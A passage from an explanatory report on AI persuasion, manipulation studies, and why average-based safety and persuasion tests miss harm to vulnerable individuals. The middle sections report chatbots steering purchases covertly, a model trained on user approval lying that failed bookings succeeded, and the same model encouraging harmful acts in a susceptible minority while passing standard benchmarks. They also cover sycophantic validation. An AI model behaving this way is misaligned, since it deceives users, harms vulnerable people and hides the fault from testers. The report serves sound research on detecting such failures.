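Hackenburg and Margetts expected tailoring to help more in conversation than in a single message. It hardly did in the larger experiment, but the "untailored" chatbots there were already adapting to each participant. Researchers can easily withhold profile data from a chatbot, but they can hardly stop it from adapting during a conversation, because it has to respond to what the user types.

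The 0.43 points therefore measure what profile data add to a chatbot that can already ask questions and read the answers. The first personalisation method gave the model the participant's opinion and the reasons for it, which many people would have explained in their first message or two. The data may have added little because the chatbot could learn the most useful part from the conversation.

Measuring the value of live adaptation requires a comparison with something that cannot adapt. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues compared conversations with a fixed 200-word message from the same model. The conversations were more persuasive by 2.94 points (41%) for one model and 3.60 points (52%) for another. Live adaptation may explain some of this difference, but a nine-minute conversation also contains more claims than a short text and holds attention longer. By contrast, Argyle, Busby and colleagues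 (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither interactive exchanges nor messages tailored to personal data were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. A better test would hold length and the number of facts constant and vary only whether the model could see the participant's replies.

Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, tested a chatbot that adapted during conversations to information people do not choose to give. Twenty-four participants wore a virtual-reality headset and argued aloud with a chatbot that opposed their opinions. In half of the conversations, the researchers sent the chatbot data on the participant's heart rate and pupil size after each turn and told it to infer the person's state and adjust its tone. During the first two conversations, participants did not know the chatbot could receive this data. They rated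 its persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with the data and 2.33 without it. Across all four conversations, opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's side, on a seven-point scale, when it had the data.

These effects are large, but they may not come from the signals. The chatbot received extra instructions along with the data, and it also asked fewer questions and made more statements. The researchers could have separated the effect of the signals from that of the instructions by giving the chatbot another person's heart rate with the same instructions. The estimate for opinions is also very uncertain because the study had only 24 people, and its confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 1.07.

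A chatbot with memory blurs the distinction between adapting live and using a profile, because what it learns in one conversation becomes profile data for the next. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, studied this over five days with 992 people who asked a chatbot for relationship advice. For some participants the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, for others it had the results of a survey, and for the rest it had neither. Whichever version people used, their views of the chatbot's competence, its usefulness and their closeness to it changed mainly through repeated use, although personalisation did affect how they sought advice and shared information. The chatbot was not trying to persuade anyone, so the study does not show whether memory makes a chatbot more persuasive.

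### Chatbots that steer purchases

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) report the closest experiment to the loan chatbot. They invited 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose a book from a real catalogue and secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Participants used either a search page or a chatbot running one of five leading models.

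When the search page put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of participants chose one, about the rate expected by chance. The share was slightly higher, 26.8%, when a chatbot only listed sponsored books first. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to take a sponsored book, 61.2% did so, and fewer than one in four of these participants noticed any steering. When offered a dollar in place of their books, they kept the books about as often as people in the other groups.

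The chatbot may have used what participants said about their tastes to pick a sponsored book close to what they wanted, since so many were available. It may also have just described sponsored books more attractively. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because every persuasive chatbot was free to adapt, nor did it test what a profile would have added. It does show that a chatbot can redirect many purchases when people choose between similar, inexpensive products, though they would probably be harder to steer if they were choosing a loan.

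Disclosure did not help much. When the researchers warned participants and labelled the sponsored books, the share who chose one fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, which was not a statistically significant drop. Studies of tailoring have had similar results. Matz and colleagues found that people preferred advertisements matched to their personality just as much after learning that an AI had tailored them. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) found that pop-up warnings did not remove the advantage of political advertisements tailored to personality.

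### Which alarms the evidence weakens

Experiments give little support to the idea that tailoring messages to each person multiplies the average persuasive power of AI. A campaign with a profile of every voter would probably persuade only slightly more people than a campaign using the same model without profiles. Many people have feared that personal data would make propaganda far more powerful since 2016, when the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica used data on 50 million Facebook users to target political advertisements. Language models then seemed to remove the last obstacle, the cost of writing a separate message for everyone.

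The results also cast some doubt on the example of the 50 messages. Hackenburg and Margetts cite earlier research suggesting that political messages tend to move different kinds of people in broadly similar ways. If so, a persuader gains little by matching messages to people, because the best message for one person is usually good for others too. Commercial messages may be different, since customers vary in what they want and can afford, but existing product experiments are too small, or make too easy a comparison, to settle this.

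AI can be persuasive even without tailoring. Untailored chatbots moved political opinions by eight points or more, and a chatbot with no special profile nearly tripled the share of people who picked a sponsored book. Restricting the use of personal data would leave most of that influence in place.

Traders may also know more about each person than the researchers did. None of these experiments gave an AI system years of someone's purchase records and let it learn from repeated sales which approach worked on that person. The model trained to choose personalised replies came closest, but it had only a few facts about each participant and one conversation about politics. The experiments also measured how far people were persuaded, not whether they were misled. A small average gain can hide large effects on some people.

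Once a trader has the data and the model, an extra tailored message costs almost nothing, so even a small gain may be worth having. Tailoring can therefore spread without being especially powerful. A chatbot will adapt to each customer whether or not this sells more insurance, so regulators will face a different conversation for each customer.

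## AI persuasion and manipulation tests that report averages

AI developers face much the same difficulty as regulators. They want to know whether a new model could manipulate people, but the model will hold a different conversation with each person. Some developers therefore pay thousands of participants to talk to the model, then measure how the participants' opinions or choices change. The results are averages, which for mathematical reasons can show only a limited amount about any one person.

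### What a trial can show about individual effects

Write Yᵢ(1) for the opinion that participant i would report after talking to a chatbot, and Yᵢ(0) for the opinion the same participant would report without the conversation. The individual effect is

Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)

Researchers can observe only one of these terms for each participant. They can still estimate the average effect, because the mean of the differences equals the difference between the means. Writing E for the mean over everyone in the study,

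E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

The people who talked to the chatbot supply the first mean on the right, and the control group supplies the second.

No similar shortcut exists for how much the effects vary between people. The usual measure of variation is the standard deviation, which describes how widely values spread around their mean. The square of the standard deviation of the individual effects is

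σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀

Here σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations of people's answers with and without the chatbot, and ρ is the correlation between the two answers each person would give. Researchers can estimate σ₁ and σ₀ from the two groups, but to estimate ρ they would need both answers from the same people.

Suppose the answers, on a scale from 0 to 100, have a standard deviation of 25 points in both groups. If ρ is 1, the individual effects have a standard deviation of zero, so the chatbot moved everyone by the same amount. If ρ is −1, their standard deviation is 50 points. The data fit every value of ρ from −1 to 1 equally well. A correlation of −1 is hard to believe, since the chatbot would have to turn its strongest opponents into its strongest supporters and vice versa. But even a correlation of 0.9 implies a standard deviation of about 11 points. If the average effect were three points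 and the individual effects followed a bell curve, roughly four people in ten would then have moved away from the chatbot's view.

Comparing the two groups' full lists of answers also cannot show whether the chatbot moved many people a little or a few people a lot. Suppose that, without the chatbot, 100 people would give the answers 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. If the chatbot moves everyone up by one point, the answers run from 1 to 100. If it moves only the person at 0, raising that answer to 100, the answers again run from 1 to 100. The average effect is one point in both cases, and a researcher comparing these answers with a control group's would see the same result.

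Trials can narrow the possibilities. If answers are clearly more spread out in one group than in the other, the chatbot cannot have moved everyone equally. Asking for people's opinions beforehand also helps. If first and final ratings had a correlation of 0.9 in both groups, and the average effect were the same at every starting opinion, the upper limit in the example would fall from 50 points to about 22. That is still large compared with the average effects in most studies.

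Averages of how long persuasion lasts are ambiguous in the same way. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people a month after their conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the average effect remained. This could have happened because everyone kept about two-fifths of the change, or because about two-fifths of the people kept all of it and the rest kept none.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the model to argue either for the theory or against it. Neither side consistently changed average belief more than the other, but arguing against the theory produced more large changes, which the averages alone would not have shown.

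### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro in their manipulation study. They ran the same three tasks in three countries, for nine experiments in total, with 3,749 participants in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India.

In the policy task, participants considered a national proposal, such as replacing India's farm subsidies with direct payments to farmers. They could then sign a petition and give part of a bonus of about $3 to a campaign group the researchers had invented. In the finance task, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a stable fund and a risky one, and could stake a further $1 bonus on their choice. In the health task, they considered two fictitious supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation, and could give up some of their bonus for a trial supply.

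The researchers counted people who passed a cut-off instead of averaging how many points people moved. Participants who initially opposed the chatbot's side counted as "flipped" if they crossed the midpoint of the scale. Those who were neutral or already leaned its way counted as "strengthened" if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. The table gives the share of eligible people who met each cut-off, calculated from the study's published counts.

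| Outcome | Information cards | Chatbot given a goal only | Chatbot told to use manipulative cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Finance: flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Health: flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |

In finance, both versions of the chatbot changed far more beliefs than the cards did and led more people to stake their bonus. Both also outperformed the cards on policy, leading more people to sign the petition but not significantly increasing donations. In health, only the version told to use manipulative cues flipped significantly more preferences than the cards did. The other version strengthened significantly fewer preferences than the cards, and neither version significantly affected what people did.

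A cut-off discards the size of each change. Someone who moves from 49 to 51 counts as having flipped, while someone who moves from 5 to 49 does not.

The counts also do not show how many people the chatbot influenced. In the finance task, 52% of people who read the cards invested their bonus, compared with 62% of those who talked to the version told to use manipulative cues. That version might have persuaded 10% of people to invest and affected no one else's choice. Or it might have persuaded 48% who would otherwise have kept the money, while putting off 38% who would have invested it. The second possibility is far-fetched, but the two percentages are consistent with both extremes and with anything in between.

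Besides efficacy, the researchers measured how often the model used eight kinds of manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. Another language model read the policy conversations and found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies from the version told to use them, and in 8.8% of replies from the version given only a goal. This judging model was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but it agreed with human labellers only 57% of the time on a harder set.

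Although one version used cues more than three times as often, the two versions did not differ significantly on any of the policy outcomes. The researchers conclude that a model's propensity to use the cues does not reliably predict its efficacy in influencing people. The averages support this, but the cues could still have strongly affected particular people if some gave in to them and others reacted against them. People changed their beliefs less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it maligned other groups or cast doubt on sources such as the news. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting.

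A cue rate is an average. If every conversation contained five replies, a rate of 8.8% could mean that about 9% of people received a cue in every reply, or that 44% received a cue in just one.

The study provides little evidence about the people a trader might single out. The researchers did not test what a personal profile would add, and they leave "highly personalised, subliminal techniques to exploit vulnerable populations" to future work. They asked participants about their attitudes to AI and, in the finance task, their financial literacy and willingness to take risks, but they report the chatbot's effects by task, not by any of these traits.

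### Why an average may not hold elsewhere

In health tests, Gemini 3 Pro was no more persuasive than a set of cards unless it was told to manipulate people. In finance, the same model with a similar goal raised the share of people who flipped, from 35% to 62%. Akbulut and colleagues therefore recommend testing a model in each high-stakes area where people are likely to use it.

They cannot say exactly why the results differed. When discussing health, participants found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable, possibly because its built-in safeguards made it stiffer on that subject. The health cards resembled reviews from other users and were much more persuasive than the finance cards, which gave analysts' opinions. Part of the difference in results may therefore come from the cards rather than the chatbot.

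The comparisons between countries don't show whether the chatbot had more influence in one country than another, because they pool everyone in each country, including people who only read the cards. Indian participants' outcomes differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American outcomes differed in five of 12. For example, Indian participants were more willing to give up money for a supplement. To test whether the chatbot's influence varied by country, the researchers would have to calculate the difference between the chatbot and card groups in each country, then compare those differences.

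An average effect can change with the mix of people, even if each kind of person always reacts the same way. Suppose a chatbot moves people who trust AI by ten points and everyone else by two. The average effect will be six points if half the population trusts AI, and 8.4 points if 80% does. People's susceptibility can also change. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a brief intervention made people harder to persuade.

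### Eight weeks with a covert chatbot

Most experiments take place in a single sitting, and participants discuss a topic the researchers assign. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and the third group then had one openly persuasive conversation.

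Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects were equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a persuasive conversation.

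This result is good evidence that a chatbot that tries to persuade people only when an opportunity arises would shift few votes on a single policy. On the yes-or-no question, an average shift of one percentage point means that at least one person in 100 answered differently because of the chatbot, and possibly more if it hardened other people's original views.

The average also combines people who talked to the chatbot about the policy with any who never mentioned it. If only one participant in ten raised the subject, and the chatbot had no effect on the rest, a one-point average would mean an average effect of ten points on those who raised it. The lower figure is better for predicting the effect on the whole electorate, because many voters would never raise the subject either. The higher figure would be more useful to a person who often discusses the policy with a chatbot.

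The conclusion is less reassuring about sales. A shop's chatbot does not have to wait for customers to mention the product, because they came to buy something. The loan chatbot can bring up insurance in every conversation, so it is more like the openly persuasive chatbot. However, customers have less reason to stay in the conversation than people in a paid study do.

### From averages to safety thresholds

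Some AI companies have safety frameworks that define dangerous levels of ability and require the companies to check whether a new model has reached one. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists manipulation as one of four areas of potentially severe risk. The others are cyberattacks, AI research done by AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

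Google DeepMind has an exploratory threshold for manipulation, called a Critical Capability Level, which is meant to help track models that people could misuse to "systematically change beliefs and behaviors" in ways that could lead to severe harm (Google DeepMind, 2026). Experiments like those of Akbulut and colleagues provide evidence of whether a model has this ability, and the company first published some of their results in its safety reports on Gemini 3 Pro. The company's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses manipulation as a form of misuse. It covers how someone might use the model to cause harm, how testers drew out its full abilities, what outside testers did, and how the model was assessed against the threshold.

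Google DeepMind's description gives no figure for how far beliefs must change, or in how many people. To decide whether a model has reached the threshold, evaluators have to judge what an experimental result implies about severe harm, because causing such harm in order to observe it would be unethical. Akbulut and colleagues use small stakes as an indicator, reasoning that slight harm to each person could add up to serious harm across a society. Someone has to decide whether a model that can influence what people do with a $1 bonus could also influence what they do with their savings.

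The result also depends on which experiment the evaluators use. They would record an effect of 21 points if they judged a model by an open conversation like the one in the study by Velez and colleagues, but 1 point if they judged it by eight weeks of covert persuasion.

Researchers can interpret an average by comparing it with a familiar form of influence. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), by Chen, Kalla and Le, compared seven leading models with campaign advertisements in two experiments with 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than the advertisements, with Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. Averages work well for this kind of ranking, but campaign advertisements are a weak benchmark. Research cited in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that they move vote choice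 by an average of only 0.7 percentage points, which researchers could not distinguish from zero.

For some kinds of harm, the average is the right figure. An election depends on the total number of votes, so if a chatbot produces a net gain of one percentage point among ten million voters, its candidate gains 100,000 votes. Who those voters are and how strongly they now feel don't affect the result.

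An average can miss serious harm to individuals. Suppose one model moves everyone's opinion by two points, while another moves one person in 50 by 80 points and has no effect on the rest. The second model's average is 1.6 points, so a two-point threshold would flag only the first. Yet few people would lose much from a two-point change of opinion, while an 80-point change could lead someone to empty a savings account.

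Reports of improved safety raise the same problem. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes measures that reduced models' "opinion-shift scores" by up to 62.36% without harming their general abilities. A fall of that size in an average effect could mean that the model now shifts everyone's opinions much less, or that it no longer shifts most people's opinions but still shifts those of a susceptible few as much as before.

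### Evidence that people respond alike

If people responded to persuasion in much the same way, its average effect would be a reasonable guide to its effect on each of them. The political scientist Alexander Coppock defends a view close to this in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), drawing on survey experiments in which randomly chosen Americans received information or arguments about politics. Democrats and Republicans often start far apart, but the same message tends to move both in the direction it argues for by similar amounts, so they remain about as far apart as before. A 2020 study by Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck similarly found, across 59 experiments, that campaign advertisements had small effects regardless of who saw them or who had paid for them.

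This work makes some of the worrying possibilities less likely. If an advertisement strongly persuaded a third of its audience and repelled another third, the two groups would probably differ in something that surveys record, such as party, age or education. Experiments on AI indirectly support this. If people responded very differently to the same argument, matching arguments to people should have helped more than it did in the experiment by Argyle and colleagues, or in the study where personalising added only 0.43 points. But poor profiles of the participants could also explain those results.

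The main limitation of this evidence is that it compares groups. An experiment that compares Democrats with Republicans measures how the average effect differs between the parties, but not how much the effect varies among people within each party. Two parties with the same average effect could each include a few people whose views changed a lot. Researchers can divide people in more ways to look for these differences, but only by traits they have recorded, and a political survey is unlikely to include whether someone has just left hospital.

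Coppock's experiments also mostly used fixed messages about public issues, not sales pitches chosen to suit each recipient. Large differences between groups are less likely when the average effect is small, so findings about advertisements that barely change votes may not hold for chatbots that move opinions by eight points.

Some research on chatbots points the other way. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) followed 770 people who discussed divisive topics with one of four leading models. They concluded that the models persuaded only susceptible people, and that trust in AI and emotional appeals contributed. If so, the average would understate the effect on susceptible people and overstate it for everyone else. But persuasion could also increase trust, since people who find a chatbot's arguments convincing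 have a reason to trust it.

The average effect in a random sample is also a poor guide when a trader can choose whom to approach. Suppose a sales pitch has an average effect of one point, and individual effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 11 points. A trader who could identify the most responsive tenth of customers and send the pitch only to them would raise its average effect to about 20 points. If everyone responded alike, the trader would gain nothing by selecting customers. The weak results of tailoring experiments suggest that no system can yet select people nearly that well, at least from the data researchers have provided.

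## AI safety tests that assume a typical user

A chatbot can harm some people even when nobody is using it to sell anything. Developers usually test a model before release by asking it a fixed set of questions and scoring the answers, often without specifying who is asking. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) argues that such tests in effect assume an "average user" and so hide how much the risk varies between people.

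### Training that singles people out

Developers commonly train models on people's ratings of the models' answers. When developers use paid raters, the model usually has no information about who will rate an answer, so training favours whatever pleases raters in general. Developers can also train on free feedback from users, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button. Users often reveal something about themselves in conversation, so training on their feedback can favour different behaviour with different people.

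Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what could happen when a chatbot is trained on its users' approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play its users. In each round, the simulated users talked to the chatbot and gave its replies a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers then trained the chatbot to give more replies like the approved ones and fewer like the rejected ones, and started the next round with the new version.

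In the first experiments, all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour. In one setting, they wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed without their knowledge. They tended to disapprove when the chatbot mentioned an error. After training, the chatbot often told them the booking had succeeded, or suggested that they reconsider the trip.

In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. The researchers also tried a more realistic mix of users, in which most approved of sound advice and a minority approved of encouragement to go ahead. Each user's description hinted at their group by presenting them as either independent or gullible and reliant on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were in the susceptible group, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Treating everyone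 the same way would have lost it the approval of one group or the other.

Williams and colleagues then ran public tests for toxic language and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Chatbots trained only on users who rewarded bad behaviour often scored about the same as before training. The therapy chatbot trained on a group of users of whom 2% were susceptible scored the same as the original model.

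The small size of the group only partly explains why the public tests missed the harmful behaviour. The tests probably contained none of the cues that triggered it, so asking more questions of the same kind would not have helped. By contrast, if a tester had tried the therapy chatbot on 1,000 of the simulated users, about 20 would have been susceptible, and anyone reading their conversations would have noticed the harmful replies. Williams and colleagues warn against blindly relying on "population-level benchmark statistics" to detect this problem.

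The researchers' attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to stop the therapy chatbot's harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data, though this kind of training did improve scores on the public tests. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some settings, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying and instead learned to talk people out of booking, which is harder to detect.

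The researchers decided what the susceptible users would reward and made sure that these users' descriptions revealed their susceptibility. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn in training to identify a small minority of such users, but it does not show how many real users reward harmful replies or how easily a model could recognise them.

### What later studies confirmed and changed

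Some real users seem to reward replies that may be bad for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort someone's beliefs, replace their own value judgements or lead them to act against their values. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of these effects received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. This supports an assumption behind the earlier experiment but does not show that training on the ratings taught Claude to single anyone out.

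Sycophancy can also make a model's answer depend on who is asking. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarises a study of 11 models, which in 48% of cases supported whichever side of a moral conflict the user took. The same model could therefore tell both people in a quarrel that they were right, which a test that presents only one side cannot detect.

In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model cannot tell which users want validation. They used an existing method for training empathetic chatbots, in which a simulated user's emotional reaction serves as the reward. By default, 24.6% of these simulated users privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. The researchers trained models with this share varied from zero to 50%, then gave each model 1,000 Reddit posts describing a conflict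 and asking whether the poster was to blame. Reddit users had already judged half of the posters to be at fault.

The original model told 34% of the at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong, without naming any fault of theirs. This rate rose by three to four points for every ten percentage points the researchers added to the share of validation-seekers in training. Training without any validation-seekers left it almost unchanged. Models trained with validation-seekers could still tell the two kinds of poster apart about as well as before, but they took everyone's side more readily. Asking for honesty gave no measurable protection. In these models, the rate rose by 11 points for at-fault posters who asked to be told directly if they were wrong, and by 13 points for those who didn't.

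When the researchers instead gave the model each user's goal during training, it behaved much more like the therapy chatbot. It sided with at least 96% of people who said they wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and sided with other at-fault posters less often than the original model had. Training therefore seems to single out a minority only when the model can recognise its members. When it can't, the minority's preferences change how it treats everyone. Chatbots that remember earlier conversations have more information for recognising people, so targeting may become more likely as memory improves.

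Standard tests missed the change even when it affected everyone. One test counted warm replies as validating even if they also told the poster what they had done wrong. On another, which measures sycophancy, most of the trained models scored within about four points of the original model. These tests failed because they measured the wrong thing. A simple average of how often the models told at-fault people they were blameless would have revealed the problem.

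Zhang and colleagues worked mainly with one small model and one type of simulated user. They also checked publicly released models that other developers had trained for empathy. When people who were at fault asked for honesty, five of the six usable models sided with them more often than the models they were built from did, though other differences in training could explain this.

### The same answer for different people

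A model can also put some people at greater risk by treating everyone alike. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether it is selfish to want everything to stop sometimes, and the chatbot replies that it is not selfish to feel overwhelmed and want a pause. The reply may comfort a person joking about stress at work, but someone considering suicide could take it as permission. Wu, Sun and colleagues use this example in *Personalized Safety in LLMs* (2025) and rate the reply's safety at five out of five for the person joking about work and one out of five for the person considering suicide.

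The PENGUIN benchmark contains 14,000 scenarios, half based on Reddit posts and half synthetic, on subjects such as health, money and relationships. Each scenario pairs a question with a profile of up to ten facts about the user, including age, job, mental health and current emotion. Six models answered the questions with and without the profile, and GPT-4o, which always had the profile, scored every answer. The average score rose from 2.79 to 4.00 out of five when the models had the profile.

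Part of this improvement was almost guaranteed. The score averages ratings for sensitivity to risk, empathy and how well the answer fits the user's circumstances. A model given no information about those circumstances can hardly do well on the third rating.

Kempermann and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the answers the same and changing only the information given to the judge. They collected answers to general questions about health and money from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another model, acting as the judge, scored each answer from one to seven, with and without a user profile written by someone with professional experience in healthcare or finance. Without a profile, the answers scored about five, or "safe". With the profile of a user who had few vulnerabilities, they scored five or six. For highly vulnerable users, such as someone with low income, heavy debt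 and a chronic illness, the same answers scored three, or "somewhat unsafe". Scoring without a profile was therefore similar to assuming a user with few vulnerabilities, much as the law's average consumer is more careful than many real consumers.

The researchers did not check the judging model's scores against human experts' scores. The judging model may have given lower scores partly because a profile that lists misfortunes makes any advice look risky. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, although it appeared for all three models and both subjects.

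Users could try to close the gap by explaining their situation. In a second experiment, the researchers added one, three or five personal facts to each question. This raised the scores for highly vulnerable users from three to almost four, still about a point below the scores the judge gave when it could not see the profile. The facts that professionals considered most relevant and those that ordinary users said they would be most likely to mention produced similar results, since the two lists largely overlapped.

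Models may also fail to use information they already have. In *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?*, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models a user's profile and a request that would be harmless from most people but dangerous from that user. In one example, a person with anorexia asks how long someone can go without eating. The models refused only 18.6% of these requests on average. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused 63.8%, but it also refused about 30% of similar requests from users described in ordinary terms, such as a healthy adult with no criminal record.

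This test measures safety crudely, because it counts only refusals as safe. An answer that tactfully warned the user about the risk but still gave the information would fail. A model would also fail if it told someone with a record for arson how to start a fire quickly, even though that person might be going camping. Many people would object to a chatbot that withheld ordinary help because of their medical history or criminal record.

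More recent work suggests that information about users can both help and harm. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) tested eight models that can interpret images. Without the user's background, the models were fairly good at spotting visible hazards but did not connect those hazards to the user's vulnerabilities. Adding the background improved their scores on every measure. But *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) warns that details remembered from earlier conversations can lead a model to treat a harmful request as legitimate. Standard safety tests miss this risk too, because they assume that a model has no memory of the user.

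Developers have begun to use such information for safety. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to another in rare, high-risk cases. OpenAI reports that safe responses improved by 39% in tests involving suicide and self-harm across several conversations. It keeps the notes for a limited time and does not use them for general personalisation. That restriction matters because a record of someone's distress would also be useful to a trader looking for susceptible customers.

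### Small percentages of a very large number

Even when only a tiny share of users are at risk, they can number in the millions. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated the weekly share of users who showed signs of three kinds of trouble. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) later put total weekly users at 1.2 billion. Multiplying the shares by that total gives the estimated number of people, assuming the shares have not changed and apply to all of these users.

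| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, out of 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 840,000 |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.8 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.8 million |

These figures are rough, and adding them would count some people more than once. They also do not measure how many people ChatGPT harmed, since many of these users would have been unwell anyway and may have received a helpful reply.

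Rare conditions are hard to count because false alarms can outnumber real cases even when the false alarm rate is low. Suppose one user in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis or mania, and the detection system finds all of these people but wrongly flags six others in every 10,000. The measured share would be 0.07%, as in the table, but the true number would be 120,000 people, not 840,000. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to detect enough of the real cases.

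The choice of unit also affects how rare a problem looks. The same signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.01% of messages, a seventh of the share of users who showed them. Sharma and colleagues counted conversations with Claude and found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in fewer than one in 1,000 and signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300. A million conversations would therefore include fewer than 1,000 with that risk and about 3,300 with those signs.

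Estimating harm also requires knowing how often the chatbot responds badly to people in trouble. Suppose it did so with 1% of the 1.8 million people who showed signs of suicidal planning. That would be 18,000 people a week, but only 0.0015% of all users. If a tester read the conversations of 10,000 randomly chosen users, about 15 of them would show such signs, and the tester would have roughly an 86% chance of finding no bad responses to them.

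OpenAI therefore also tests its models on conversations chosen because they are likely to go wrong. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, an updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. The 9% failure rate cannot be applied to the 1.8 million people in the table, because the test conversations were much harder than typical ones. The company also estimated that the update had reduced unsatisfactory responses to such users by 65% in real use, but it did not publish the rate before or after. Outsiders would need one of those rates to work out how many people still receive a bad response.

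### What average scores can still do

Average scores are still useful for comparing models. If one model is safer than another for every kind of user, it will rank higher on any average. Wu and colleagues' results give some idea of how much a ranking changes when models know more about the user. They developed a system that lets a model ask the user a few questions before answering, and compared the same models' average scores with and without it.

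| Model | Answering straight away | After asking about the user |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 3.15 | 4.06 |
| QwQ-32B | 3.13 | 4.55 |
| GPT-4o | 2.94 | 3.83 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.75 | 3.91 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.55 | 3.22 |
| Deepseek-7B | 2.64 | 3.07 |

The top two models stay at the top and the bottom two at the bottom, so the simpler test distinguishes strong models from weak ones, but it is a poor guide for choosing between models with closer scores. QwQ-32B starts level with LLaMA-3.1-8B and finishes half a point ahead, while Qwen-2.5-7B overtakes GPT-4o.

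As with persuasion scores, an average safety score can favour the model that is more dangerous for a few people. If one user in ten is vulnerable, a model that scores 6 out of 7 with most users but 2 with vulnerable users averages 5.6. This is higher than the 5.45 average of a model that scores 5.5 with most users and 5 with vulnerable users.

Testing every kind of user is impossible. Even if each of PENGUIN's ten facts had just three possible values, they would produce 59,049 profiles, and each would need many questions. Kempermann and colleagues accept that comprehensive testing may be intractable, and their study used only six questions on each of eight themes.

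Testers who cannot cover every user can focus on the facts about users that matter most, instead of assuming a typical user. When Wu and colleagues gave models one fact about the user at a time, information about mental health raised the average score from 3.12 to 3.97, while gender raised it only to 3.33. Kempermann and colleagues recommend concentrating on highly vulnerable users facing high-stakes decisions, which would make the task much smaller.

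This works for dangers that testers can anticipate, such as giving risky financial advice to someone in debt, but less well when training has taught a model to respond to cues that nobody has identified. Williams and colleagues suggest checking a model's replies to the kinds of users it met in training, where those cues would appear. Only the developer can do this, and the models that Williams and colleagues used as judges still sometimes missed the subtler manipulation.

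## Proposals to change whom the law protects

Just as safety testers can test with a more vulnerable user instead of a typical one, lawmakers can change which consumer a judge has to imagine. They could describe the average consumer more realistically, or treat everyone online as susceptible. More radically, they could drop the shared standard and let a trader's duties vary by customer.

### A more realistic average consumer

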